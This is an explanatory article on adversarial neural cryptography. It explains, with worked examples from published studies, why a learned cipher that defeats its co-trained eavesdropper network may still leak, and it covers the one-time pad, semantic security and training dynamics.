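# Why beating a co-trained adversary network is weak evidence of security

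## The training game and the security claim drawn from it

Adversarial neural cryptography produces a cipher by training neural networks instead of designing an algorithm by hand. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes to reduce a chosen measure of error, called the loss. In this method, two networks learn to exchange encrypted messages while a third learns to read them in transit. Abadi and Andersen (2016) introduced the method at Google Brain in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* and named the networks Alice, Bob and Eve after the stock characters of cryptography.

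Alice encrypts, Bob decrypts and Eve eavesdrops. Alice and Bob share a secret key that Eve lacks. By the end of a successful training run, Bob recovers almost every bit of the messages, while Eve does little better than guessing at random. Inferring from this that the cipher is secure goes well beyond the result. Engineers make the same inference about privacy filters, image classifiers and language models trained against an automated attacker, so the problem matters outside cryptography too. The cipher is a good place to begin because cryptographers have worked out in detail what "secure" should mean for a cipher.

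### The three networks and their losses

In each round Alice receives a message $P$ and a key $K$, both random strings of $N$ bits, where $N$ is 16, 32 or 64. Alice outputs the ciphertext $C$, which consists of $N$ real numbers between −1 and 1. Bob receives $C$ and $K$ and outputs a guess at the message. Eve also outputs a guess, but receives only $C$. Every message comes with a fresh key, although 16-bit keys will sometimes repeat by chance because there are only 65,536 of them. Eve is passive and cannot alter messages, inject new ones or start a conversation.

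Alice and Bob have the same design. The first layer can mix any message bit with any key bit, and four more layers combine small groups of neighbouring values. Eve's design is nearly identical, but its first layer is smaller because Eve receives no key. Abadi and Andersen wanted networks that could learn to combine a message with a key without a particular method built in.

To score a guess, they add up the absolute differences between the guess and the true message, position by position. Counted in bits, a completely wrong bit adds one. Eve's loss is the average of this distance over random messages and keys:

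$$L_E = \mathbb{E}_{P,K}\left[\,d(P, P_{\text{Eve}})\,\right]$$

Bob's loss $L_B$ has the same form, with Bob's guess in place of Eve's. Alice and Bob train together, and on paper their joint loss is

$$L_{AB} = L_B - L_E^{*}$$

where $L_E^{*}$ is the loss of the best possible Eve against the current Alice, "best" meaning best over all settings of Eve's weights. Lowering $L_{AB}$ makes Bob more accurate and Eve less so.

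Taken literally, the minus sign tells Alice and Bob to make Eve as wrong as they can, and that would be a mistake. An Eve that gets all 16 bits wrong has the whole message in hand, because it need only flip every bit of its answer. The harmless Eve is one whose guess carries no information about the message, and for random bits this means that half of them are wrong. Abadi and Andersen therefore trained Alice and Bob on a different formula:

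$$L_{AB} = L_B + \frac{(N/2 - e)^2}{(N/2)^2}$$

Here $e$ is the number of bits Eve gets wrong. With $N = 16$, the second term is zero when Eve misses 8 bits and reaches its maximum of 1 when Eve misses none or all 16. When Eve misses 6, two fewer than expected by chance, the term is only 1/16. Abadi and Andersen squared the term so that Alice and Bob would not be penalized much when a randomly guessing Eve gets a little lucky. They acknowledge that, as a result, their trained networks typically let Eve recover slightly more of the message than random guessing would.

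Abadi and Andersen approximate the best Eve for each new version of Alice, rather than computing it, by having the networks take turns training. Alice and Bob train for one minibatch, a group of up to 4096 random message-key pairs, and then Eve trains for two. This ratio gives Eve a slight computational edge without fitting it too closely to the current Alice. Early on, Alice and Bob may use something as simple as a fixed letter shift. Eve learns to undo it, and Alice and Bob move to codes that make more use of the key. In one 16-bit run that Abadi and Andersen plot, Eve's guesses kept improving until about step 10,000, when Alice and Bob countered, and by about step 15,000 the networks had essentially met the training goals. One example of the accuracy threshold for such a run was an error of at most 0.05 bits per message for Bob, with Eve only one or two bits better than guessing.

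An Eve of this kind is a co-trained adversary, an attacker network that trains in alternation with the system it attacks and whose failure is part of that system's training goal. A post-hoc attacker is built or trained after the system has stopped changing. Abadi and Andersen used both kinds. After freezing their ciphers, they trained new Eves against them, and these recovered more of the messages than the co-trained Eve had.

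### XOR and the one-time pad

A perfect cipher was available to Alice and Bob all along. It rests on XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. To encrypt the four-bit message 1011 with the key 0110, Alice applies XOR at each position:

| | |
|---|---|
| Message | 1011 |
| Key | 0110 |
| Ciphertext | 1101 |

Bob XORs the ciphertext with the same key and gets 1011 back, because a second XOR with the same bit undoes the first. When the key is random, the same length as the message, and used only once, this is the one-time pad.

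Suppose Eve intercepts 1101. If the message was 1011, the key must have been 0110. If the message was 0000, the key was 1101, and if it was 1111, the key was 0010. Each of the 16 possible messages fits exactly one of the 16 equally likely keys, so the ciphertext gives Eve no reason to prefer any message to any other. The general proof in Joy of Cryptography's *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset* uses the same reasoning. For any message $M$ and ciphertext $C$ of $n$ bits, only the key $M \oplus C$ encrypts $M$ to $C$, where $\oplus$ is XOR, and that key has probability $1/2^n$ whatever the message was. The proof holds however much computing power Eve has, because trying every key only gives her a list of all possible messages, with nothing to mark the right one.

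Abadi and Andersen's set-up permits the one-time pad, because keys are random, fresh and as long as the message, but their networks learned a different scheme. In the run whose ciphertexts they inspected, the values were often not clean bits, and flipping one key bit significantly changed three to six of the 16 values, where XOR would have changed one. The proof that the one-time pad is perfectly secret therefore does not apply to the networks' scheme, and a long enough key does not guarantee that a particular pair of networks has achieved perfect secrecy.

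### What the attacker knows

Proofs like this one assume that Eve knows how the cipher works. The assumption goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that an encryption method should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* gives the modern form, in which security must lie only in the choice of keys, and everything else, including the algorithm, counts as public knowledge. This is practical because people can replace a leaked key quickly but would have to design a new algorithm if the old one leaked, and because outside experts cannot examine a method that its owners keep hidden. The principle requires people to design a cipher as if its algorithm were public, even if they never publish it.

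For a learned cipher, the algorithm is Alice's trained weights. An attacker who knows the algorithm, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, could copy Alice, run it on any message under any invented key, and study how the ciphertext changes. The co-trained Eve has no access to those weights. It gets some of the same benefit indirectly, because its loss compares each guess with the true message, so it trains on a great many pairs of ciphertext and message under constantly changing keys. But it learns nothing about the key in use beyond what a single ciphertext reveals.

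Cryptographers grade attacks by access, meaning what the attacker may see or ask for. In rising order the usual grades are:

1. A ciphertext-only attack uses intercepted ciphertexts and nothing else, apart from general knowledge such as the language of the messages.
2. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has some of the messages that belong to the ciphertexts. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park called such a stretch of known or guessed text a crib.
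3. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages and obtains their encryptions under the secret key.
4. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also obtain decryptions of ciphertexts of its own choosing.

Eve is the weakest kind of attacker on this list, and it is weak even for that kind because it gets only one ciphertext per key and the messages are random bits, with no grammar or letter frequencies to exploit. The list has no separate grade for knowing the algorithm because cryptographers assume that every attacker knows it. In machine learning, however, companies often keep their models' weights private, and access to the weights then counts as an extra power.

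The attacker gets to choose the messages, even though real correspondents write their own, because outsiders nearly always have some influence over what people encrypt, and a guarantee that holds for the worst choice of message holds for every other choice. The one-time pad meets this standard as long as each key encrypts only one message.

### One Eve or every attacker

A security claim must specify which attackers it covers as well as what access they have. A successful training run supports only the claim that one Eve network, with its particular weights, gets about half the bits wrong. A cryptographic definition requires that every attacker in a given class have a negligible chance of doing better than guessing. The standard class, as in the university course notes *Formal Models for Cryptography*, is probabilistic polynomial-time algorithms, which may make random choices and whose running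 time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter, such as key length.

If Eve belongs to the class, the class statement implies the statement about Eve. The reverse does not hold, because a single successful attacker anywhere in the class refutes the class statement. This is why cryptographers put little trust in trials alone. Boneh and Shoup (2016) warn in the preface to *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that no amount of unit testing will uncover a security vulnerability. Before Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), people called a cipher good based on intuition, experience and the failure of known attacks, according to the textbook chapter *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems*. Shannon instead asked under what conditions no attacker could learn anything. The defeat of a trained Eve is evidence of the pre-Shannon kind, except that the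 attack is automatic.

Cryptographic security is defined against all efficient adversary programs. In Abadi and Andersen's formulas, the loss $L_E^{*}$ measures only how well the best adversary that one network design can express performs. In practice, training replaces that best Eve with whichever Eve two minibatches have produced.

"Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography" acknowledges these limits. It says that its model of the adversary "avoids quantification", meaning that the model has no "for every attacker" clause, and that it "results in much weaker guarantees" than classical cryptography provides. The paper defends the model as simple and sometimes appropriate, and gives a fair example. Suppose an engineer wants one component of a large network to make decisions without using some sensitive attribute of a person. The engineer can treat that component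 as Eve and encrypt the attribute against it. The adversary is then a known piece of software that won't devise new attacks, so a claim about one attacker may be close to what the engineer needs.

Readers made the stronger claims. In late October 2016, Android Authority's *Great, now Google's AI is coming up with its own encryption methods* (2016) described an encryption method that "even another AI cannot decrypt". John Biggs of TechCrunch joked about robots talking in ways that neither people nor other robots could crack, a line repeated in The Christian Science Monitor's *Google researchers build networks that invent their own encryption*. In *Teaching a Neural Network to Encrypt* (2016), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that the algorithm "isn't any good" and called it a perfect example of "Schneier's Law", the principle that anyone can design a cipher that they themselves cannot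 break. A reader commenting on that post in 2017 still argued that the networks merely reproduce the one-time pad, since the key and message have the same length, and that nobody without the key would ever decrypt the result. The blog review *Learning to protect communications with adversarial neural cryptography* (2017) gave the fairest assessment, arguing that the scheme was never meant to protect real information and that criticizing it for failing to do so misses the point.

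Later work has used the training game with the aim of protecting data, including in semantic communication, where networks transmit the learned features of a text or image that matter for its meaning or for a task. *Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation* (Kaaki, Slim and colleagues, 2026) trained such a system with an adversarial objective and measured its protection by the eavesdropper's BLEU score, which rates the overlap between a produced text and the correct one from 0 to 1. The score fell to about 0.07 on a clear channel. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) alternates updates against a "continually improving eavesdropper" that has the same design as the corresponding part of Bob. Both results concern particular eavesdropper networks. In one of its two settings, *Privacy-Preserving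 Semantic Communication over Wiretap Channels with Learnable Differential Privacy* (2025) instead uses a post-hoc attacker, whose failure would be stronger evidence of security because the eavesdropper knows that learned noise protects the data and trains only after the legitimate network is complete.

### How much a pass is worth

Something can be weak evidence and still be evidence, so it helps to have a way of measuring it. Codebreakers had one during the Second World War. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper in a modern edition, calls it the factor principle:

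$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{probability of the data if the theory is true}}{\text{probability of the data if the theory is false}}$$

The odds of a theory are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The factor, now usually called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. Evidence supports the theory when the factor is above 1 and counts against it when the factor is below 1. The Italian study *Sulla decifratura di Enigma* (2020) explains in its account of this technique that the logarithm of the factor is the weight of the evidence. Turing measured this weight in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure, and two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four of other men.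 Learning that a man died in bed therefore gives a factor of 8/3, or 4.3 decibans, in favour of heart failure.

Now let the theory be that a cipher is secure, and the data be that Eve ends at chance. A secure cipher practically always passes this test, so the top of the fraction is close to 1. Everything then depends on the bottom, the share of *insecure* ciphers that pass as well. The figures below are invented for illustration and start from a 10% probability that the cipher is secure:

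| Insecure ciphers that pass | Factor | Decibans | Probability of security after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 13.0 | 69% |
| 50% | 2 | 3.0 | 18% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 11% |

In the bottom row, the experimenter learns almost nothing from the test, no matter how many messages Eve failed to read. But if Eve reliably reads messages at well above chance, the test shows that the cipher leaks.

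Insecure ciphers are likely to have a high pass rate when Eve is co-trained, because Alice and Bob's loss directly rewards them for Eve's failure. They earn the same reward whether they remove a leak or move it to a place where the current Eve does not find it. Training therefore selects for ciphers that Eve fails to break, so the leaking ciphers it produces are much more likely to pass than leaking ciphers chosen without regard to Eve.

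Experimenters can rule out some of the ways a cipher could pass without being secure. In *Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* (2026), two standard learning programs attacked a cipher with ten possible messages. Their accuracy stayed at one in ten however much data they collected, but was almost perfect once they had the masking key. The second result makes it unlikely that the programs were simply incapable of the task. It does not show that they would notice a faint or intricate leak, and the authors caution that their numerical evidence is not a formal proof of security.

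Repeating the test with the same kind of Eve adds little evidence of security. Turing added up decibans only for pieces of evidence that are independent both when the theory is true and when it is false. The failures of five Eves with the same design and access do not meet that condition. If the cipher leaks in a way that this design cannot detect, all five will miss it, so the fifth failure adds almost nothing to the first.

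## How a leaking cipher passes the eavesdropper's test

A cipher can have a leak that no Eve will reveal, however large the network or long its training, because Eve's task does not reward finding that leak. Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) published such a cipher in *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*. Their Alice and Bob were so much simpler than Abadi and Andersen's that the finished cipher could be written as a formula and checked by hand.

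### Eight message bits and five masks

The cipher encrypts an eight-bit message, $p_0$ to $p_7$, under an eight-bit key, $k_0$ to $k_7$. Each ciphertext bit is one message bit XORed with a mask made from one or more key bits:

| Ciphertext bit | Message bit | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | $p_0$ | $k_3$ |
| $c_1$ | $p_3$ | $k_0$ |
| $c_2$ | $p_2$ | $k_0 \oplus k_3 \oplus k_4 \oplus k_5 \oplus k_6 \oplus k_7$ |
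| $c_3$ | $p_1$ | $k_0$ |
| $c_4$ | $p_4$ | $k_1$ |
| $c_5$ | $p_5$ | $k_2$ |
| $c_6$ | $p_6$ | $k_2$ |
| $c_7$ | $p_7$ | $k_1$ |

Perfect secrecy for eight random bits requires eight masks that vary independently. This cipher has only five, because $k_0$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ each serve twice. When two ciphertext bits share a mask, XORing them cancels it:

$$c_1 \oplus c_3 = (p_3 \oplus k_0) \oplus (p_1 \oplus k_0) = p_1 \oplus p_3$$

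In the same way, $c_4 \oplus c_7 = p_4 \oplus p_7$ and $c_5 \oplus c_6 = p_5 \oplus p_6$. Anyone who knows the cipher and intercepts one ciphertext therefore learns whether the two message bits in each of these three pairs match. This narrows a random message from 256 possibilities to 32, so the cipher leaks three bits per message. These bits leak even when every message has a fresh key, and reusing a key would do far more damage.

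The one-time pad can turn a given message into any of the 256 ciphertexts, as the proof in Joy of Cryptography shows, but this cipher can turn it into only 32 of them.

One of the three leaks follows from the way Coutinho and colleagues set up the networks. Alice and Bob are the same network with the same weights, so running the cipher twice with one key must return the original message. Alice moves $p_3$ to position 1 and $p_1$ to position 3. When Bob runs the same network, position 1 comes out as $p_1$ XORed with both masks, which is correct only if the two masks are equal. So any swap of two message bits forces them to share a mask. This doesn't explain the other two leaks, because $p_4$, $p_5$, $p_6$ and $p_7$ all stay in place and the cipher could have given each its own mask.

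### Why Eve still gets half the bits wrong

Coutinho and colleagues judged this cipher insecure but secure against Eve. Suppose Eve detects that $c_1 = c_3$ and infers that $p_1 = p_3$. Because the message is random, the two bits are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1. If Eve guesses the same value for both, it gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time, so it averages one error, the same as if it guessed each bit independently at random.

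The same holds for the whole message. A random mask still covers every bit, so each bit, taken alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the ciphertext. Eve's loss adds up the errors on individual bits and ignores any relation between them. Every possible answer therefore has the same expected loss, and so does every setting of Eve's weights, so training has no slope to follow. Even the ideal Eve in Abadi and Andersen's formulas would get half the bits wrong on average. Alice and Bob already receive the full reward for defeating Eve, so training does not push them to change the cipher.

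In effect, a reconstructing Eve pushes Alice and Bob to cover every message bit with some key material. It does not push them to cover different bits with different key material. The most extreme case is a cipher that XORs all eight message bits with the single key bit $k_0$. The ciphertext is then either the message itself or the message with every bit flipped, and still the average error is four bits out of eight. The table compares this made-up cipher with the learned one and the one-time pad, assuming random messages and an attacker who makes the best possible use of the ciphertext:

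| Cipher | Bits leaked | Average bits wrong | Chance of guessing the whole message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | 0 | 4 | 1 in 256 |
| Coutinho and colleagues' example | 3 | 4 | 1 in 32 |
| One key bit for all eight message bits | 7 | 4 | 1 in 2 |

*Learning to protect communications with adversarial neural cryptography* describes a better goal than the one it measures. It suggests that Alice and Bob should minimize the mutual information between Eve's guess and the message, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It then equates this, for encryption with a shared key, with making Eve's answers indistinguishable from random guesses. But a guess with half its bits wrong can still carry information about the message. If Eve just put the ciphertext bits back in message order, its guess would be wrong half the time but would still carry all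 three leaked bits.

The same problem arises in physical-layer security, which uses noise in a communication channel to keep a message from an eavesdropper. Harrison, Sarmento and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Short Blocklength Codes for Secrecy*, warn that a high error rate at the eavesdropper does not mean that nothing has leaked. *An Overview of Physical Layer Security with Finite-Alphabet Signaling* (2018) states that a high bit error rate satisfies none of the secrecy requirements the paper lists, although it remains a practical guide for designing codes. Harrison and colleagues propose looking at the whole distribution of errors over short blocks instead of the average. That would help here, because an attacker whose guesses satisfy the three relations recovers the entire message eight times as often as it could against the one-time pad. But it helps only if the attacker guesses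 that way, and Eve's loss does not reward doing so.

Papers on learned ciphers still use the average. *Neural Networks Meet Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2024) interprets an Eve loss of 8 on 16-bit messages as random guessing, and concludes that Alice and Bob can secure their communication from an eavesdropping network. Eve did better than guessing when it trained twice per batch instead of once, so the score does reveal some leaks. For learned image transmission, *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations* treats a smaller gap between Bob's accuracy and Eve's as a sign of a larger leak. The eight-bit cipher would look perfect by an analogous measure, since Bob makes no errors and Eve is at chance.

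*Helper-Assisted Coding for Gaussian Wiretap Channels* (2026) reports the probability of decoding errors and separately estimates the mutual information between the message and the signal the eavesdropper receives. The estimator is a neural network that takes both the message and the signal as input, so it can in principle detect a relation such as $c_1 \oplus c_3 = p_1 \oplus p_3$. However, a low estimate might mean only that the trained network failed to detect a dependence between them.

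Counting keys is sometimes enough to find a leak without training anything. Tyler, Fadul and Reising (2024), in *Transformers*, trained a cipher for eight-bit messages against an Eve that tries to reconstruct them. They also checked that the ciphertext changes when the key does, which they regard as necessary for a one-time pad. In the 16 encryptions they print, each ciphertext is the message XORed with a mask that depends only on the key, so the network did find something close to a one-time pad. However, it has only 70 keys for 256 possible messages, so each ciphertext can come from at most 70 messages. This rules out at least 186 messages and leaks at least about 1.9 bits about a random message. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as much randomness in the key as in the message, whatever network is used.

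### A vote of yes or no

Coutinho and colleagues argue that Eve cannot exploit the leak, but their argument assumes that messages are random, and real messages are not. Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy (2012), in *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel*, criticize physical-layer security for defining secrecy only for random messages. They point out that people send files, votes and other structured data. Compressing the data first does not make it random. A vote, for example, still has only a few possible values.

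Suppose the message is a vote, sent as the letter Y or the letter N in ASCII, the standard code that represents characters as numbers. Counting positions from 0 on the left, the table shows both letters encrypted with the learned cipher under the key 10110010:

| | Y | N |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 01011001 | 01001110 |
| Ciphertext | 10101111 | 11101000 |
| $c_1 \oplus c_3$ | 0 | 1 |

Eve can read every vote without the key by computing $c_1 \oplus c_3$. Changing the key flips either both bits or neither, so their XOR is always 0 for Y and 1 for N.

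An attacker with less prior knowledge also learns a good deal. Eve may know only that the message is a capital letter, which means its first three bits are 010. Because $p_1$ is then known, $c_1 \oplus c_3$ reveals $p_3$, and the other two relations narrow the choice further. Eve can limit the letter to P, V or Y from the ciphertext of Y, and to A, G, H or N from the ciphertext of N.

On messages like these, even Eve's original task would have exposed the leak. Y and N differ in four of their eight bits, so someone who guesses the vote blindly gets two bits wrong on average, while an Eve that uses the ciphertext can get none wrong. The right benchmark here is an attacker who knows which messages are likely but doesn't see the ciphertext, rather than half the bits wrong. Abadi and Andersen used such a benchmark in a separate experiment on hiding one of several correlated numbers. They trained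 a network called Blind Eve that knew only how the hidden number was distributed, and measured how much better the real Eve did. In their main experiment on encryption, the messages were uniformly random, so leaks that concern only relations between bits went undetected.

### Which of two messages did Alice encrypt?

Testing on votes would catch this leak, but another cipher might protect votes and leak something else. Cryptographers therefore use a stronger requirement called semantic security, defined by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. An attacker who sees the ciphertext should be hardly better at computing any function of the message than someone who knows only its length. The function could be the first bit or, in an example from Bellare and colleagues, the XOR of the first two bits. The learned cipher fails on functions of this kind.

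Nobody can train a separate Eve for every function. Fortunately, a single test covers them all. Take two messages, $M_0$ and $M_1$, and let Alice encrypt one of them, chosen by a fair coin. The attacker sees both messages and the one ciphertext, and says which message Alice encrypted. Bellare and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as

$$\text{advantage} = 2 \times \Pr[\text{attacker is right}] - 1$$

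which is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. Security requires the advantage to be negligible for the best attacker and for the worst pair of messages.

The test covers every function because an attacker who can compute some function of the message can use it to tell apart two messages on which the function differs. Bellare and colleagues prove that the best advantage in the two-message test is between one and two times the best advantage in computing any function. Their proof applies to messages hidden by channel noise and attackers with unlimited computing power. The equivalence was already well known for ordinary encryption and attackers with limited computing power.

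On the eight-bit cipher, the change of question transforms the result. If the two messages are random, they agree on all three leaked bits with probability 1/8. In that case the attacker can only guess, and otherwise it is certain of the answer. An ideal attacker is therefore right with probability

$$\frac{7}{8} + \frac{1}{8} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{15}{16}$$

An attacker who picks the messages can pick Y and N and be right every time. Even if the cipher leaked only one such relation, an ideal attacker would win three times in four on random message pairs, while an Eve that tries to reconstruct the message would still be at chance. An Eve trained to tell which of two messages was encrypted therefore has a training signal, which puts training pressure on Alice and Bob to remove the leak.

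In 2016, Abadi and Andersen remarked that one could try to restate Eve's goal as distinguishing the ciphertexts of two different messages, but they did not pursue the idea.

### Three ways of training the same network

Coutinho and colleagues tried it. They designed Alice and Bob's network, which they call CryptoNet, so that it could learn XOR and people could read what it had learned. Ordinary XOR jumps between 0 and 1, and training needs quantities that change smoothly. CryptoNet therefore turns each bit $b$ into an angle, adds up angles, and turns each sum $a$ back into a value between 0 and 1:

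$$f(b) = \arccos(1 - 2b), \qquad f^{-1}(a) = \frac{1 - \cos a}{2}$$

A 0 becomes the angle 0 and a 1 becomes $\pi$, or half a turn. Two 1s add up to a full turn, which converts back to 0. A 1 and a 0 add up to half a turn, which converts back to 1. Adding angles is therefore the same as XOR. A single layer of weights between the two conversions sets how much each message bit and key bit contributes to each output. When the weights are whole numbers, an odd weight includes a bit in the XOR and an even weight leaves it out. With other weights, the outputs can fall between 0 and 1.

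The one-time pad is one of the ciphers CryptoNet can express, but random real-valued weights would practically never produce it. Coutinho and colleagues trained networks for messages and keys of 4, 8 and 16 bits under three conditions.

Without Eve, Alice and Bob trained only to communicate. One of the resulting ciphers swapped two pairs of message bits and did not use the key.

When Eve saw only the ciphertext, the game was close to the original. Alice and Bob minimized Bob's error minus five times Eve's error, with Eve's error capped at one half. They trained for 5 minibatches for every 10 of Eve's. The eight-bit cipher above came from this condition.

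The two-message Eve network received two messages and one ciphertext, and predicted which message the ciphertext came from. Coutinho and colleagues call this a chosen-plaintext attack and describe Eve as choosing the messages. In the training they report, however, Eve's network only classifies the pairs it receives and sees one ciphertext at a time. A full chosen-plaintext attack allows much more access.

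| Training condition | Runs | Communicated without error | Learned the one-time pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Eve | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Ciphertext-only Eve | 60 | 49 | 4 |
| Two-message Eve | 60 | 59 | 58 |

In these figures, communication counts as successful if Alice and Bob make no errors after the experimenters round the network's weights. The results therefore describe the rounded ciphers, and the unrounded networks might leak in other ways. Coutinho and colleagues counted a cipher as secure if it was the one-time pad.

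The ciphertext-only Eve had some effect, because 4 runs found the one-time pad and none did without an Eve. But 45 of the 49 working ciphers were not one-time pads. With 16-bit keys, 11 of 20 runs communicated and none was secure. Coutinho and colleagues stopped a run when Bob's error was close to zero and Eve did no better than guessing, or after 100,000 rounds if that never happened. They do not report how many of the 49 working ciphers met the first condition. If all 49 did, only about one in twelve of the ciphers that beat Eve was a one-time pad.

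The two-message Eve, though a stronger opponent, also made communication more reliable. Coutinho and colleagues suggest that a weak Eve leaves Alice and Bob with too many acceptable solutions, so training can get stuck among them, whereas a strong Eve leaves only the one-time pad.

They had much better grounds for calling 58 ciphers secure than Eve's failure to break them. They read the rounded formulas and found that each message bit had its own key bit, so the one-time pad's security proof applies. Unlike Abadi and Andersen, they did not retrain Eve against the finished ciphers, because they could reason about the formulas directly. Retraining would have been useless for the eight-bit example anyway, since a new Eve with the same task would have the same flat loss.

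### Was it the question that made the difference?

Coutinho and colleagues attribute the poor results of the original game to Eve's job being too hard, which lets Alice and Bob get away with weak ciphers. Giving Eve an easier question, on this view, forced them to find a strong one. The experiment does not isolate that cause, because several other things changed at the same time:

| | Ciphertext-only Eve | Two-message Eve |
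|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average bit error | Cross-entropy, a standard loss for choosing between classes |
| Eve's minibatches for each one of Alice and Bob's | 2 | 20 |
| Weight of Eve's error in Alice and Bob's loss | 5 | 7 |
| Eve's design | Any sufficiently complex network | Built from generalized XORs |

The two-message Eve in the last row computes XOR-like combinations of the bits in the two messages and the ciphertext, four combinations for each bit of message length. A single combination can represent $c_1 \oplus c_3 \oplus p_1 \oplus p_3$, which is what an attacker needs to exploit the leak in the eight-bit cipher. Coutinho and colleagues knew what the leaks would look like, built this Eve to find them, and increased the number of combinations until she was very good at breaking the kind of cipher that CryptoNet learns.

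Part of their explanation can be confirmed without an experiment. For leaks like those in the eight-bit cipher, a ciphertext-only Eve mathematically cannot do better than chance, so training it on twenty minibatches instead of two would not have helped. The task had to change before Eve could penalize such leaks. It is still unknown how much of the increase from 4 one-time pads to 58 came from the new task alone. Training a two-message Eve of ordinary design on two minibatches for every one of Alice and Bob's would help answer this.

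*Neural Cryptography*, a student project at MIT by Modesitt, Henry and colleagues, came closer to changing only Eve's task. It used the same type of networks and training procedure as Abadi and Andersen, but gave Eve a message and a possible ciphertext and asked whether they belonged together. None of 100 runs succeeded, and Eve was almost always right. This suggests that Alice and Bob's success in the original game owed a lot to Eve's task. But Alice's ciphertexts were strings of real numbers, and if the false ciphertexts had a different format, Eve could have spotted them without looking at the message. The students added random noise to the false ciphertexts to make them look more like real ones, but this hardly hindered Eve.

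They then replaced the networks with ones that combine each message bit only with the key bit in the same position. Although this makes XOR much easier to find, Alice and Bob learned it, or its equally secure complement XNOR, in only about one run in twelve. More often they learned a cruder operation that let Bob recover about 75% of the message and held Eve to about 60% accuracy. Giving Eve a better task therefore does not reliably produce a secure cipher, and the 58 successes out of 60 depend heavily on the networks that Coutinho and colleagues chose.

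Their setting was also small. The longest key had 16 bits, each message had a fresh key as long as the message, and the right answer was a cipher that the network could express in one layer. Coutinho and colleagues leave open whether a network could learn to encrypt a long message securely with a short key, as practical ciphers do. They advise against using neural networks for encryption in real systems. They also say that the two-message game alone cannot guarantee security, because the result depends on having an adversary strong enough to break weak ciphers. They could build one for CryptoNet because they understood every cipher it could learn, but they call doing so in general "a hard open problem".

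## Why the eavesdropper lags behind the cipher it trains against

Coutinho and colleagues' eight-bit cipher defeated Eve because Eve's task did not reward finding the leak. Other learned ciphers have leaks that the task does reward and that a network of Eve's design can learn to exploit, but the co-trained Eve misses them because the cipher keeps changing before it can learn to. Once Alice stops changing, a new Eve with the same design and task recovers noticeably more of the plaintext.

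### A moving target

In Abadi and Andersen's formulas, $L_E^{*}$ is the loss of the best possible Eve, so no Eve can have a lower loss. Apart from small sampling errors, Eve's measured error can therefore overstate a cipher's secrecy but not understate it. The closer training brings Eve to the best possible Eve, the smaller the overstatement.

In each round, Alice and Bob adjust their weights on one minibatch, which changes the cipher slightly. Eve then trains on two minibatches, which moves its weights only a little, so they still mostly fit ciphers that Alice no longer uses. Alice and Bob next follow the gradient, the direction of change that lowers their loss fastest. Part of that gradient comes from the current Eve, so training rewards any change that spoils its guesses. If Alice swaps two ciphertext positions that both leak, for example, a newly trained Eve would read as much as before,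 but the current Eve has to relearn part of its task. Image classifiers trained against a quick single-step attack can similarly lower their loss by spoiling that attack rather than by becoming more robust.

Giving Eve more training in each round might reduce the lag, but it could fit Eve too closely to the current Alice. Research on generative adversarial networks (GANs) shows that a stronger opponent can also make the other network harder to train. In a GAN, a generator network produces fake samples, such as images, while a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones, and the two usually train in turns. In theory, the discriminator should be close to its optimum before each generator step. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why this fails in practice. A perfect discriminator's output is constant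 around every fake sample, so a small change to the generator doesn't affect the output, and the generator has no direction in which to improve. A common alternative loss avoids this problem but makes the updates unstable. The opponent that is most useful for training may therefore be too weak for a security test.

An adversary that gets a fixed number of updates can also fall further behind as its opponent improves. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, state that a discriminator cannot stay optimal if it has the same learning rate as the generator and a fixed number of updates per generator update, and they prove this for a linear case. As the fakes approach the real samples, the discriminator's gradient shrinks, so it needs more steps to make the same progress. By analogy, when the ciphertext leaks less, Eve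 has less to learn from in each minibatch but still gets only two. The analogy is loose because Abadi and Andersen used an optimizer that adapts its step sizes.

### Training in circles

Even a long training run may not let Eve catch up, because the cipher may not settle down. Two networks with opposed losses may not settle the way a single network trained on a fixed loss usually does.

A toy game with two numbers illustrates the difficulty. Eve controls $x$, Alice controls $y$, and Eve's score is the product $xy$. In each round Eve adds $y$ to $x$, which is a gradient step towards a higher score, and then Alice subtracts the new $x$ from $y$, a gradient step towards a lower one. The only position at which neither has a reason to move is $x = y = 0$. Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the game goes as follows:

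| After round | $x$ | $y$ | Eve's score | Best score for a new Eve against this $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | unlimited |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | unlimited |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | unlimited |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

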